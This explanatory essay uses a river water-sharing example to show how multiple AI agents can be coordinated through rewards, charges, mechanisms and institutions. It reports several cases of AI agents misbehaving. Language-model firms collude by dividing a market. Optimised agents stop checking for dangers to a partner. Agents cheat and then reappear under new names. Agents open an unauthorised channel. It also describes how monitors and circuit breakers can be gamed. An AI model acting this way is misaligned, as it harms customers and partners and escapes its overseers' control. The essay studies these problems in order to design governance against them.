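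If the fish in the village downstream need 50 units of water, the members can leave 40, obey every rule and still ruin the village's catch. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a group's norms often affect outsiders, and they look to courts, legislatures and negotiation to manage the conflict. These help the village only if a wider authority covers the whole river, or if the members let the village call in the mediator.

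A shared objective can ignore outsiders just as easily as agreed rules can. But if the objective included the village's losses, they would count in every decision, whereas a right to object helps only if the village notices the harm in time.

### When to choose an objective, rules or both

A gap in an objective is more dangerous than a gap in a set of rules, because the whole system pushes towards a high score. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay warns that optimising an incomplete objective can move resources away from whatever it omits. If the river's score counted only water delivered to homes and fields, the agents would have a reason to drain the wetland. A gap in the rules matters mainly when a member finds and exploits it, as with the trading bots Edelman and colleagues describe, which obey the letter of financial regulations but not the spirit.

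Rules can be wasteful, however. If the city's reservoirs are full and the crops are dying, a fixed cap prevents the farms from using water the city doesn't need, unless the rules also allow trading. Rules can also leave nobody responsible for noticing if the river gets worse even though everyone is complying.

A designer should choose a shared objective if the members accept a common measure, have to act together, and can include in the objective nearly everything that matters to the people affected. A flood-warning service might meet these conditions, since all three members want early warnings and few false alarms. Rules are better if the members disagree about goals but can mostly act separately and can see whether the others comply.

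Many systems without a controller will need both rules and a shared objective, with the rules setting fixed limits and the agents pursuing a narrow objective within them. The river's members could require that at least 30 units of water stay in the river and that every household has drinking water, then let their agents minimise the cost of pumping. The agents must not be able to breach the limits to get a better score. The members would also need someone to settle unclear cases and a way to amend the limits. If they can neither agree on a measure nor observe each other's conduct, neither approach is likely to work, and it would be safer not to let their agents act together.

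## Turning a shared objective into incentives for each member

Suppose the city, the farms and the trust do agree on a narrow objective, the total value of the water they withdraw. Each agent still works for its own owner, so the members need rewards or charges that give them a reason to raise that total value. These are hard to design because each member controls only its own pumping, while the total depends on everyone's. If the total falls, a member can't easily tell whether its own pumping or someone else's was the cause. AI researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

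### The withdrawal game

In a simple version of the river, member i takes xᵢ units of water and the total is T. Pumping gets more expensive as the river drops, so each unit is worth 12 − T points to whoever takes it. We can treat the points as money, so that adding them up makes sense. Member i's payoff and the group's score are

uᵢ = 12xᵢ − xᵢT

G = 12T − T²

If a member takes slightly more, it gains 12 − T per extra unit but lowers the value of the xᵢ units it already takes, so it stops when 12 − T − xᵢ = 0. All three members face the same equation, so each takes 3 units, the total is 9 and the group scores 108 − 81 = 27. The group's highest possible score is 36, reached when 12 − 2T = 0 and the total is 6. Selfish members take too much because each ignores how its pumping lowers the value of the others' water.

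Researchers use games like this to study people and, more recently, language models. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026), four players share a resource. Players acting selfishly each take about 18.4 tokens, but the group's total payoff is highest when each takes about 11.5.

Giving every member the whole group's score as its reward would remove the conflict on the river, since each would then want a total of 6. But in a group of a thousand, each member's reward would depend almost entirely on the other 999, so a member would struggle to learn which of its own actions had helped.

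### Difference rewards

A difference reward pays each member the group's score minus the score the group would have had without that member's action. On the river, this is

Dᵢ = G(T) − G(T − xᵢ)

The second term depends only on T − xᵢ, the amount the others take, so it stays fixed when member i changes xᵢ. Any change in xᵢ therefore changes Dᵢ and G by the same amount. Each member stops changing xᵢ when 12 − 2T = 0, so the total is 6.

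That equation contains only T, so the difference reward fixes the total but not the shares. The members could take 2 units each, or the city could take all 6. Suppose they start at 3 each and the city adjusts first. The others already take 6, so the city's best choice is 0. Nobody then has a reason to change, so the city is left with no water because it went first. If all three adjust at the same time, they all drop to 0. Each then sees that the others are taking nothing and jumps to 6, for a total of 18. The members would need a separate agreement about shares and a rule about who adjusts when.

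David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then at NASA, worked out the general theory. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), they asked how to reward many learning agents so that a system with little central control achieves a good score on a given measure. Their examples included satellites, planetary rovers and power grids. Their later paper, *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, sets out two criteria for a good reward. It should be "factored", meaning that any action by a member that raises the group's score also raises that member's reward. It should also be learnable, meaning that it depends much more on the member's own action than on everyone else's.

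The shared score is factored but becomes hard to learn from in large groups. A difference reward is also always factored, and it is usually easier to learn from. Tumer and Wolpert tested this on 100 faulty measuring devices. Each device had an agent that decided whether to include it in a group, and the goal was for the group's errors to cancel out. Agents that received the shared score had difficulty learning. Agents did best with a difference reward that compared an agent's action with its average action. With 1,000 agents, this reward beat a simple search by a factor of up to twenty.

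Difference rewards are usually a steadier signal than the shared score, but not always. In the river example, suppose the city takes 2 units while the others' total swings between 3 and 5. The group's score is 35 either way, but the city's difference reward swings between 8 and 0. Difference rewards help most when much of what the others do has nothing to do with the member, because subtracting the score the group would get without the member then removes that noise.

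### Potential games and the limits of good rewards

Difference rewards also make the river a potential game, a type of game that Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined in 1996. In a potential game, whenever one member changes its action, its reward changes by the same amount as a function Φ that all members share. With difference rewards, Φ is the group's score. If members take turns and change their actions only when they gain, every change raises the group's score, so they can't return to an earlier combination of actions.

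Members can still get stuck. Suppose a flood channel works only if the city and the farms each open a gate, and opening one gate alone wastes water. If both gates are closed, neither member can raise the score alone, but they could raise it by opening both gates together.

Finding the best joint plan can be extremely difficult even when everyone wants the same thing. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that the problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents who each see only part of the situation and must act over several steps. No method can therefore solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, although a single planner who sees everything can. The theorem concerns the worst case, so practical problems such as managing an ordinary river may be much easier. But it shows that a decentralised team needs more than a good reward.

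### Credit among language-model agents

Recent experiments suggest that language-model agents respond to private incentives as the theory predicts, though some models are more generous than others. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) gave an agent a choice between answering its own question, worth 0.35 points, and paying a fee to discover a danger to its partner. The pair's success was worth 1 point, which the two agents split in different proportions. Investigating was always better for the pair, but it was better for the agent only if its share was larger than 0.35 plus the fee.

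GPT-5.6 Sol never investigated when its share was just below that threshold and always did when it was just above. Claude Opus 4.8 investigated in 46.3% of the cases where doing so lost it points, and Claude Fable 5 in 97.9%, although both understood the payoffs. Their explanations sometimes put the partner's safety first. But when the agents had to run the whole process themselves, with no scripted partner, Fable 5 investigated in only 5.6% of episodes at a fee of 0.15. A group that relies on goodwill would need to test it under the conditions its agents will face.

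Malenfant also found that rewarding a team's success can teach agents to rely on a pattern in the game instead of investigating. Automatic prompt optimisation raised the success rate of Muse Spark 1.1 teams from 22.2% to 100%, while their investigation rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The agents had stopped checking because the most attractive option in this game was always the dangerous one. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke that pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

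Difference rewards have produced modest gains in training. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small models on mathematics. In each pair, a Thinker drafts the reasoning and a Solver answers. The Thinker's reward is based on the pair's result minus the result the Solver gets alone. In the main comparison, this method beat a shared reward for all four models, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points, on the test closest to the training problems. Results on other tests were mixed, and one model fell from 57.5% to 45%. The method also used extra computation, and the comparison didn't give the shared reward the same amount.

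Removing a whole agent may be the wrong comparison. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trace Is the State* that removing an agent changes what every later agent reads, so it measures the value of having the agent at all. They instead replace one message with another the same agent might have written, then replay the rest of the run. A two-agent team trained this way scored 82.8% on the same mathematics test, against 74.5% for a team trained with one score per run.

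The method became less reliable in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the replays in half and checked whether both halves ranked the alternative opening messages in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents but 0.01 with ten, mostly because the first message made little difference to the final answer in the longer chain. Exact replay also requires a record of everything that affects later agents, but the river's members keep private files, and nobody can refill the river to see what would have happened if the farms had pumped less. There is also still little research on groups. Of the 69 papers on credit assignment for language models that *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys, only six are about several agents.

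### Charging members for the harm they cause

Wolpert and Tumer assumed that a designer can give the agents any reward, and so has no need for mechanisms that make them honest. Nobody can do that on the river, because each agent's goals come from its owner. But the members could agree to charge each other, and the right charge is already hidden in the difference reward. Subtracting Dᵢ from the member's own payoff leaves

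uᵢ − Dᵢ = xᵢ(T − xᵢ)

This is the harm member i does to the others, because its xᵢ units reduce the value of each of their T − xᵢ units by xᵢ. So a difference reward is a member's own payoff minus the harm it causes.

Charges of this kind are called Pigouvian taxes, after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed them in 1920. A common form is a flat fee on each unit, equal to the harm that one more unit does to the other members at the best total. When each member takes 2 units, one more unit lowers the other two members' combined score by 4 points, so the fee is 4. Each member then stops when 12 − T − xᵢ = 4, which gives 2 units each.

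| What each member maximises | Total | Group's score | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff | 9 | 27 | 3 each |
| The group's score | 6 | 36 | Any split |
| Its difference reward | 6 | 36 | Any split |
| Its own payoff minus a fee of 4 per unit | 6 | 36 | 2 each |

The fee raises 24 points, and the members are worse off than under selfish play unless they get some of it back. In a large group, they could share it equally without weakening the incentive much. With only three members, a pumper would recover a third of its own fee, so fixed refunds would work better. Whoever sets the fee has to know how much harm each unit pumped does.

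In a VCG mechanism, named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, each member reports its own value for every option. The group picks the option with the highest total, and each member pays for the loss its presence causes the others. In the example of the three plans, if each point is worth the same amount of money, P wins with 19. Without the city, the others would choose R and get 14, but under P they get 9, so the city pays 5. By the same reasoning, the trust also pays 5 and the farms pay nothing.

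A member acting alone can't gain by lying. The farms could make Q win by reporting 12 for it instead of 10, but they would then pay 10 and be left with nothing, while reporting honestly leaves them with 1. After paying, each member keeps the best total the group can reach with that member minus the best total it can reach without them. This is a difference reward in which the others may choose again. The theorem that almost every voting rule rewards misreporting doesn't apply to VCG, because VCG uses payments.

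Real agents don't always choose the strategy that is provably best for them. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested language-model agents in a sealed-bid VCG auction, where a truthful bid is always at least as good as any other, and found that whether the agents bid truthfully depended on the model.

### What payments cannot achieve

Under VCG, the 10 points that the city and the trust pay have to leave the group, because refunds that depend on the reports would bring back the reason to lie. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that a related budget problem affects even the simplest trade. Suppose the farms might sell some water to the city, each side alone knows what the water is worth to it, and either side could value it more. If both sides take part voluntarily, act in their own interest and receive no outside subsidy, no rule can ensure that they trade whenever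 the city values the water more.

The theorem rules out perfect efficiency, but good results are still possible. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, the best rule allows a trade only when the city's value is at least 2.5 higher than the farms'. This rule blocks a trade in which the city would gain 6 and the farms would give up 5, but it captures about 84% of the possible gains. The loss generally shrinks as markets get larger. On a river with three members, paying a subsidy or accepting a few missed trades may be worthwhile.

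Collusion is more dangerous because it can make the mechanism choose a plan that is worse for the group. The farms and the trust both prefer R to P. If each reports 50 for R, R wins, and it would still win if either of them were absent, so neither pays anything. The group gets the plan with the lowest true total, 14, and the city gets 0.

The review *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) notes that learning agents can come to collude without communicating, and that the classical definitions of protection against coalitions don't cover this. Using different models isn't a dependable defence. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that groups of sellers running on different models did not always collude less than groups running on one model, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers compromised with buyers more than GPT-4.1 sellers did.

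### A market designed for agents

Tomašev and colleagues want to build charges like these into a market for AI agents that is partly closed off from the outside world. In their clearest example, an agent that fills a shared database with repeated or useless text makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone, so the database charges a fee that rises the more new text resembles what is already there. Adding an entry that is 95% redundant would cost much more than adding a new, verifiable one. They accept that repetition is sometimes useful and that each kind of problem would need its own way of estimating what information is worth. A tiny tax on every interaction would discourage agents from flooding each other with messages.

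Three other parts of the design deal with misconduct and sudden failures. An agent would deposit a stake before accepting risky work and lose it if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. Its record of past behaviour would determine which jobs it could get. Circuit breakers would slow or halt trading when activity became dangerous. Agents would not be able to see the trigger points, because they would otherwise learn to stay just below them. Tomašev and colleagues also want buyers to pay more for agents with safety certificates, since careful agents cost more to run and could lose business to careless ones. They admit that many of these measures do not yet fully exist.

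*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) tested several governance mechanisms in simulations with five to ten agents, mostly simple scripted characters such as "honest" and "deceptive". Strict rules reduced total welfare by more than 40% without making the market safer. Circuit breakers worked best at a moderate setting. Charging agents for nearly all the harm they were expected to cause reduced welfare from +262 to −67 without changing the average harmfulness of accepted deals.

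That result is weaker evidence against Pigouvian charges than it looks. The scripted agents couldn't change their behaviour in response to the charge, so it only took their money. Aiersilan and Savitt report that the same charge reduced harm and raised welfare when they combined it with adaptive mechanisms. A fair test would need agents that respond to costs and have a less harmful way to do the job. The study also tried its rules on live language models, but this mainly showed that the software works with them.

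Aiersilan and Savitt varied the strength of other measures but not of stakes, and the best case for stakes is theoretical. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model an agent that can cheat its customers once and then start again under a new name. A good reputation discourages cheating, because the agent would lose future business. But a good reputation also brings in larger jobs, which give the agent more to steal.

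Suppose an agent's reputation is worth 100, a fresh start is worth 70, and setting up a new identity costs 5. Cheating then costs the agent 35, so it will cheat if it can steal more than that. A stake of 20 that it forfeits by cheating raises the limit to 55. If new identities become cheap and reputations quick to rebuild, the stake is nearly the only deterrent left. Larger stakes also make honest business more expensive, which could drive out small but trustworthy agents. Tying each agent to a verified owner would help more directly, because the owner couldn't leave its record behind.

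### The virtual governor theory

Some systems coordinate without anyone working out the right charges. *Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor*, a July 2026 preprint co-written by Michael Levin, tries to explain them. A virtual governor is the goal that a decentralised system behaves as if it were pursuing. This goal is carried by the signals among the system's parts, not by any single part.

The name comes from power grids. If demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the current falls everywhere. Each generator responds to the drop by producing more, without needing information about total demand or the other generators. Prices work similarly. When water is scarce, its price rises, so households use less and suppliers look for more. In a growing body, electrical signals among cells play this role. In each case, a problem for the whole system becomes a problem for each part, and the parts solve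 the system's problem by solving their own, without having to understand or approve of the system's goal.

The withdrawal game gives this idea an exact form, because selfish play has a potential too:

Φ = 12T − ½(T² + x₁² + x₂² + x₃²)

This function is highest when each member takes 3 units. The three selfish agents therefore behave as if they were jointly maximising Φ, although none of them has considered it. The fee of 4 per unit changes the potential to Φ − 4T, which is highest at 2 units each. This supports the preprint's practical advice to change the signals instead of trying to control each part. Its examples are taxes on pollution and subsidies for research.

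The preprint's much stronger main claim is that this mechanism is "the only way alignment can occur" in decentralised systems whose parts don't represent the system's goal. It argues that if the parts received no signal about the state of the whole, their actions would be unrelated to the whole's problems and couldn't reliably correct them.

The members could instead each install a pump that can't take more than 2 units, which would hold the total to 6 without any signal. These pumps can't adapt to a drought, but each member could also read its own rain gauge and follow a table drawn up in advance. The gauges measure the cause of the shortage, so the members don't have to send each other signals about the shortage itself. The theory's claim is more convincing for disturbances that nobody foresaw, where some feedback about the state of the whole does seem necessary.

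Feedback alone doesn't guarantee a single goal either. Suppose the city wants to pump at a different hour from the farms to avoid low pressure, while the farms want to pump at the same hour as the city to share the cost of electricity. Whatever the hours, one of them wants to switch, so they keep responding to each other forever. No single function tracks both their incentives, which illustrates Drexler's point that a system of rational agents need not maximise any score.

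The condition about what the parts represent also excludes many of the systems that matter for AI. A language-model agent, like a person, can read that the total should be 6, work out its share and explain it to the others. The preprint's abstract leaves out the condition and says that alignment in decentralised systems is "necessarily to a virtual governor", a claim the argument doesn't support.

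The preprint also connects the governor to Arrow's theorem. It says that a rule can guarantee a rational collective preference only if it behaves as if a single ordering determined it, and that Arrow called such an ordering a dictator. This misreads the theorem, because Arrow's dictator is one of the members and a virtual governor isn't. A group can also have a consistent ranking without a dictator, as in the river example, where the ranking comes from adding up the members' scores. That ranking happens to match the city's own, but the farms could overturn it by changing their scores.

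The theory is therefore most useful for describing systems that already coordinate well through shared signals, but it does not guarantee that what they coordinate on is good. The three selfish agents are well aligned in the preprint's sense because they reliably serve the goal implicit in their incentives, which is to take 9 units from a river that should lose 6. The preprint accepts that a governor's goals differ from those of the parts, and treats what a governor values as a research question.

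Even a well-designed signal can promote a bad goal if that goal leaves somebody out. Suppose every unit the members take also does 2 points of harm to the fishing village downstream. The best total is then 5 units, and the fee should rise to about 5.3. If the fee stays at 4, the members will go on taking 6 units, and they won't learn from the fee that the village is losing its fish.

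## Enforcing rules without a central authority

Suppose the city, the farms and the trust agree to take 2 units of water each in every season of the withdrawal game. Each earns 12 points a season. If the city takes 4 units while the others keep to 2, it earns 16 that season and leaves the others with 8 each. If the agreement collapses and everyone returns to taking 3 units, each earns 9. With no court or river authority to enforce the agreement, the members themselves have to make cheating unattractive.

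### Fines and the threat of collapse

Cheating once brings the city 4 extra points. If the others catch a cheat with probability p and charge a fine F, cheating stops paying when

pF ≥ 16 − 12 = 4

If the members catch one cheat in four, the fine must be at least 16, which is everything the city earned that season. If better meters let them catch half of all cheats, a fine of 8 is enough.

The city may refuse to pay the fine of 16 points. Staying in the agreement earns the city only 3 points a season more than letting it collapse, so earning back the fine would take more than five seasons. An impatient city would leave instead. The members could each deposit 16 points in advance, but then someone has to hold the deposits and decide who forfeits them.

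The threat of collapse needs no collector. Each member takes 2 units until somebody cheats, and 3 units in every season after that. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a point earned next season. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

12/(1 − δ) ≥ 16 + 9δ/(1 − δ)

The left side is 12 points every season, and the right side is 16 points now and 9 in every later season. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 12 ≥ 16 − 7δ, so δ must be at least 4/7, or about 0.57. The threat is believable because a member that expects the other two to take 3 units each does best by taking 3 itself.

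*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version. Suppose a group would settle into an outcome that no member can improve for itself by acting alone, but another outcome is better for everyone. The same kind of threat can sustain the better outcome if another round is likely enough. The worse outcome also remains stable, so the theorem shows that cooperation is possible but not that agents will reach it.

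The figure of 4/7 holds only if everyone notices cheating at once. If the members notice only one cheat in four, δ has to be at least 16/19, or about 0.84. A single faulty meter would also end the agreement for good, and every innocent member would lose 3 points a season. A shorter punishment is safer and can still deter cheating. With perfect meters and a δ of 0.9, a cheat would lose about 5.1 points over two seasons at 3 units each, which is more than the 4 it gained.

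### Ostrom's design principles

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared water, pasture or fisheries for generations, often without a distant government running them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight principles that these communities' lasting institutions tended to follow. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) explains the principles' effect in evolutionary terms, as making cooperative behaviour more successful within a group.

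One of her cases is the irrigated plain around Valencia in Spain, where farmers share the river Turia through a set of canals. In 1435, 84 irrigators from two of the canals met in a monastery to write down their rules. Farmers take water in a fixed order, and a farmer who isn't ready when the water arrives misses the turn. The next farmer in line is therefore usually nearby and has good reason to watch. Each canal's irrigators elect an official called a syndic, and the syndics meet on Thursdays outside the cathedral to judge disputes.

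The last column of the table considers what happens when the members use AI agents, which their owners can copy, rename or replace.

| Principle | In Valencia | With AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries for the resource and its users | Water rights belong to particular land | Fails if agents count as the users; works if owners or pumps do |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Each canal has its own rota, with different rules in a drought | Survives, because it concerns the river and not the agents |
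| People affected by the rules can help change them | Irrigators elect their canal's officials | Survives if owners vote; copies could swamp a vote among agents |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Waiting farmers and hired guards watch the canal | Partly survives: software can read every meter, but copies of one model may miss the same tricks |
| Graduated sanctions, from mild to severe | Fines are usually small and rise with the offence | Fails if a renamed agent gets a clean record |
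| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | The water court hears cases weekly and decides at once | Survives if the records outlast the agent |
| The right to organise | The state accepts the court's decisions | Survives for owners; agents have no legal standing of their own |
| Nested layers of government | Canals run themselves and share the river through a joint body | Survives, perhaps with an extra layer for the firms that supply the models |

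Escalating sanctions work only if repeat offenders can be recognized. A Valencian farmer who stole water still had the same field beside the same canal a week later, but an agent that changed its name would get only a first warning each time. As with reputations, the remedy is to attach the record to the owner or the pump. This is easy on the river, where pumps are few and hard to copy, but a market in software services has no equivalent that is scarce and hard to copy.

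Even an agent with a fixed name may not respond to punishment as a farmer would. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which designs rules for a knowledge base that many AI agents edit, notes that an agent with no memory between sessions can't learn from a fine and faces few social consequences for misbehaving. Its sanctions are therefore also designed to contain harm. Slowing an agent down limits how much harm it can do in a day, and suspending its privileges limits what kinds of harm it can do. At higher levels of sanction, the system notifies the agent's operator, who can pause and repair the agent. The system quarantines a broken agent by giving it less voting weight and a slower queue, but doesn't move it to a higher level of sanction.

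Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, list similar steps, such as cutting an agent off from shared memory, tools or communication channels, or excluding it for a fixed period. Having several steps matters because a system that can only admit or ban agents cannot respond proportionately to a small offence. *Governance by Design* (2026) lists this "inability to deter without excluding" among the problems its proposed institutions for agent societies should solve.

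### Extending the principles to AI agents

In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) builds on Ostrom but adds ideas from research on how groups produce reliable knowledge. He would hold the people or organisations that operate the agents accountable, and he wants records of what each agent did and which model it used. The table applies his seven principles to the river.

| Törnberg's principle | A possible rule for the river |
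|---|---|
| Members contribute to what they all use | A member must help inspect the meters before it may pump |
| Authority is accountable and open to challenge | Whoever imposes a fine gives reasons, and the member can appeal |
| Different functions stay separate | The inspector who reads the meters doesn't set the fines |
| Judges are diverse and independent | Inspectors use different models and report before they confer |
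| Criticism leads to correction | A later meter test can overturn a fine |
| People set the goals and agents choose the means | The three owners decide how much water must remain |
| The institution learns from results | The members compare two inspection schemes before choosing one |

The rule about independence adds the most to Ostrom's list. When three agents running on the same model agree that someone broke a rule, their agreement may be little better evidence than one agent's report, whereas three Valencian farmers who agree that a neighbour stole water are separate witnesses. Törnberg also warns that agents develop informal practices alongside the official rules. His example is the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents found an unauthorised channel and developed shared conventions and a division of labour.

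His test case is MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI researchers that he designed and runs, where operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing other papers. He reports no results from it and presents the principles as hypotheses. He warns, for instance, that agents might write empty reviews to earn credits and that promotion based on past performance could concentrate power among established reviewers.

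Enforcement can also do harm. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for an ICML 2026 workshop, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues warn of punishment cascades and failures of repair. On the river, the farms might punish the city for a false meter reading, the city might take extra water in return, and the trust might then punish both. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that agent societies don't simply need more punishment, and that sanctions also have to be understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible. They want researchers to test each of these qualities along with the total amount of cooperation.

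### A governance graph in a simulated market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a system with several of these features. They used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Cooperation between firms is the problem in this market, because two firms can make more money at their customers' expense if each takes over one product and leaves the other product to its rival.

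Each firm was a language-model agent with instructions to maximise its long-run profit. Both could make two products, at a cost of $40 or $50 a unit, and each firm was cheaper at one of them. The agents couldn't message each other, but they saw up to 30 rounds of prices and quantities and kept notes on their strategy. The researchers compared three regimes:

- The ungoverned firms had no rules.
- The "constitutional" firms also received a written notice that prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output. It mentioned possible monitoring, but nothing happened to a firm that ignored it.
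- The "institutional" firms operated under a governance graph, a public, machine-readable statement of the permitted states, the transitions between them, the sanctions, and the ways back to good standing.

In the graph, a firm starts as active and can move to a warning, then a fine, then suspension. A program called the Oracle checks the public data for suspicious patterns, using fixed thresholds and no language model. Another program, the Controller, carries out only the transitions that the graph allows and records each one in a permanent log. Fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and a suspended firm can't produce. Warnings expire, and two rounds of better behaviour earn a credit that reduces a fine. Every round, each firm reads its own status, the other firm's status and advice on how to recover.

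The researchers graded collusion with two measures. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared shares of a product's sales, which is 0.5 if two firms sell equal amounts and 1 if one firm sells everything. Specialisation is the spread of a firm's output across its products divided by the average, which is 0 if it makes equal amounts of both and 1 if it makes only one. Each is then compared with what competing firms would do:

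excess = (observed − competitive) / competitive

With the prices and costs in the earlier study behind the experiment (Lin and colleagues, 2024), a competing firm would make about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, for a specialisation of 0.27. The study's agents often settled near 80 and 5 instead. That gives a specialisation of 0.88 and an excess of about 2.2, which would count as severe collusion in the new experiment.

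| Tier | Excess specialisation or concentration | Ungoverned | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, mild | Any excess too small for tier 2 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| 2, moderate | Above 0.25 or 0.15 | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| 3, strong | Above 0.75 or 0.50, or both above 0.50 and 0.30 | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| 4, severe | Above 1.50 or 0.80, or both above 1.0 and 0.50 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
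| Mean tier | | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

No run was rated tier 0, which means no excess. Each column covers 90 runs, 15 for each of six pairings. Three pairings used the same model twice (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and three combined two of these models. The governance graph lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. The written prohibition had no reliable effect. With it, the mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for the GPT-5 Mini pair.

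The graph worked mainly through punishment, since its presence alone rarely deterred firms. At least one firm received a sanction in 81 of the 90 runs, and the Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines. It suspended firms only 12 times and rejected another 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern hadn't lasted long enough.

The result is impressive but has two weaknesses. The Oracle monitored concentration and specialisation, which the researchers also used to grade the outcome, so firms could improve their grade by learning what the Oracle flagged. Checking what customers paid would be more convincing. The governed firms also received notices every round advising them to diversify, while the firms with only the written prohibition got the same fixed text each time. Repeating the experiment with the notices but without the fines would show how much the fines contributed.

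The more serious limitation for a system without a controller is that the experiment still had a central party. The experimenters wrote the graph and ran the program that enforced it, and no firm could refuse a fine or leave. The experiment shows that enforced rules can work where a written prohibition fails, but the river's members would first have to decide who would run the enforcement program.

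### Enforcement by the members

The members could punish each other directly, but the punisher usually loses something too. If the trust stops trading with a cheating city, it loses that trade, while the farms benefit from the city's better behaviour without giving anything up. Each would rather the other did the punishing. Economists call a member that leaves the punishing to others a second-order free rider.

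In theory, reputation can solve this if members see whom a partner punished and why. Tewolde and colleagues compared reputation with other arrangements by having six language models play four games in which each player gains by not cooperating. They told each model to maximise its own points. In the table, 0 means everyone acts selfishly and 1 means everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average result | What it needs |
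|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | Nothing |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 0.59 | Memory of past rounds |
| Changing partners, with each partner's record | 0.32 | An honest public record |
| Changing partners, with their partners' records too | 0.23 | A longer honest record |
| A mediator that acts for players who delegate to it | 0.70 | A mediator that does what it announced |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.80 | Someone to make players pay |

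The models did worse with the fuller record, even though it should have made it easier to tell a free rider from a fair punisher. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the extra history did more harm than good. The models even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no history yet.

A mediator on the river could be a program that controls the pumps of any member that delegates to it. If all three delegate, the program pumps 2 units for each. If one stays out, the program pumps 3 for each of the other two, and the outsider can earn at most 9 points instead of 12. The members don't need to be patient, because the program responds in the same season. But the city has to trust that nobody will secretly change the program.

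The two best arrangements, mediators and contracts, rely on somebody to carry out the mediator's plan or collect the payments. Repeated play doesn't, and its result rose sharply to 0.99, about the same as theirs, when Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users kept switching to the models that scored best. This is encouraging for the river, where the same three members meet every season, but less so for open markets, where partners change often and cooperation has to depend on reputation.

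### Contracts between learning agents

A contract could fine the city 4 points for each unit it takes above 2 and split the fine equally between the farms and the trust. If the city took 4 units, it would lose 8 of its 16 points. The farms and the trust would each receive 4, which would bring each of them back to 12. The city would no longer gain by cheating, and the members wouldn't need to threaten collapse.

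In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) studied contracts in which one agent proposes payments that depend on what everyone does, and any other agent can veto the proposal. A contract changes only the agents' rewards, and they remain free to act as they like. The paper proves that if everyone can see the full state of the game and the possible contracts are varied enough, rational agents will always reach the highest total reward.

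The gains can be very unequal, because the proposer only has to leave the others as well off as they would be without a contract. If the city wrote the river's contract, it could leave the farms and the trust with 9 points each and take the other 18 of the group's 36. Limiting payments would make the result fairer but might reduce the total. Letting several members make proposals doesn't necessarily help, because the proof no longer holds and the total can fall below the best possible.

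Christoffersen and colleagues also trained groups of two, four and eight agents on five games. In one game, Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent removes waste from a nearby river, but cleaning earns nothing. Agents that learned separately left the river dirty, while agents with contracts could pay each other to clean it. Contracts did better than separate learning in every test except a two-agent harvesting game with so much space that the agents hardly got in each other's way. In the more complex games, an improved training method usually did at least as well as a single program controlling all the agents.

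In all of these tests, the simulation transferred the rewards, so an agent had no way to break a contract. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes et al., 2020) used a stricter version, in which the simulation blocked every action except the promised one. This research is good evidence about which deals agents will make when enforcement is certain, but it doesn't show who would enforce them outside a simulation.

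### When agents vote on punishments

Commons simulations come closer to self-government. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five language-model agents share a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. They talk, take what they want, and ruin the resource if they take too much. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the agents in the fishing version write their own laws as short computer programs. Software tests each law and shows its immediate effects, then the agents vote, and a law with a majority stays in force. Laws can cap catches, impose fines, redistribute savings or expel a member.

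The fish left after each harvest double, up to the lake's capacity, and each agent needs 7 units a round to stay in the game. When the lake could provide 50 units and the five agents needed 35, the share of groups that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving was 52.5% without self-government and 75.0% with it. This difference may be chance, since it is no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.211). When the lake could eventually provide only 28 units, the share rose from 0% to 2.5%.

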